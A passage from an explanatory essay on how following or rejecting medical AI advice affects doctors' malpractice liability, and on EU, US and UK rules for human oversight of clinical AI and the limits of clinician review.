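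The evidence against rejecting AI advice is milder for treatment decisions. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The US ratings are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received.

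| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points higher when it matched the AI's advice, at either dose. But even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to see every decision as reasonable. The German physicians also rated a doctor who accepted standard-care advice above one who rejected it (6.03 against 5.31). This result matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US courts leave the decision to a jury. The US results repeat those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults.

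These participants read a short written case, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. The brain bleed experiments also didn't test how jurors treat a radiologist who was right at first and then deferred to a wrong AI result. In each version with AI, the radiologist either agreed with a wrong result or rejected a right one.

Doctors may still respond to the risk. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, said that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A radiologist who thinks a flag is a false alarm may order another scan anyway, which costs money and worries the patient. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician also worried about how documenting the acceptance or rejection of AI advice, which monitoring requires, could affect their liability. A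 hospital should tell staff who can see the override log and what it will use the log for, and it shouldn't promise that the log will stay out of court.

Blame may also shift because nobody can sue software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault among an AI system, the organisation that deployed it, its user and a victim. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, the AI's share often moved to the user and the victim. If jurors in medical cases do the same, the doctor or even the patient could bear part of the AI's share.

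### The rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

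These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm CMS. The later date will therefore apply to much clinical decision support. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would let suppliers show they comply. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month.

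Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy by itself. In the spacecraft experiment, most of the students who had only been warned still overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Only the hospital can decide how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, and a supplier's warning in the manual doesn't change that workload.

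Regulators also have to decide what counts as proof of oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the software has an override button. To learn whether doctors press it when they should, a hospital needs something like a test with deliberately planted errors before launch and reviews of a sample of cases afterwards.

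In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so the X-ray tool would count as a device, while an LLM that suggests diagnoses from notes might not. Software can meet the review condition even if clinicians don't actually review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Bettelheim reports that device makers want the agency to keep its present approach and avoid imposing monitoring duties regardless of a product's actual risk.

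British rules may change too. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. For now, NHS Resolution tells clinicians to "always" check an AI result before making a clinical decision. A hospital that doesn't give clinicians time for these checks is asking for something it knows they can't do.

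### Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

All these rules depend on clinicians reviewing AI output well, an assumption that AHRQ says "does not always hold true". Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In the experiments described earlier, intensive care physicians said they would stop most of the dangerously extreme doses, but primary care physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed message drafts.

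Review may also get harder as AI does more of the surrounding work. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it (the generation effect). AHRQ warns that clinicians who rely on AI scribes may recall less about their patients. They would then have less knowledge to check the next recommendation against.

The evidence therefore doesn't justify a rule that relies on the reviewer as the main safeguard, but there are still good reasons to keep a clinician in charge of most decisions. Catching a third of the errors is valuable if those errors are dangerous and the clinician rejects little good advice. The clinician can also find out things the software has no record of, such as the state of Mrs Pryce's calf. Patients need someone who can answer their questions and change the plan. Clinicians' overrides are also often the hospital's first sign that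 a tool has begun to fail, which it would otherwise discover only after patients had been harmed.

The law could still set different requirements for different tasks. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have a duty to rely on AI only where their institution has endorsed the system and they know enough about it to make an informed judgement. By similar reasoning, a hospital could stop having clinicians review every case in a narrow task once sampled reviews show that they add more errors than they remove, and keep checking samples.

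If the hospital keeps the reviewer, it has to make the review possible. Mrs Pryce's doctor needs the original X-ray as well as the label, a few minutes to examine her, and the authority to reject the advice without having to persuade anyone first. If the doctor has none of these, signing off doesn't help Mrs Pryce and only lets the hospital blame the doctor.
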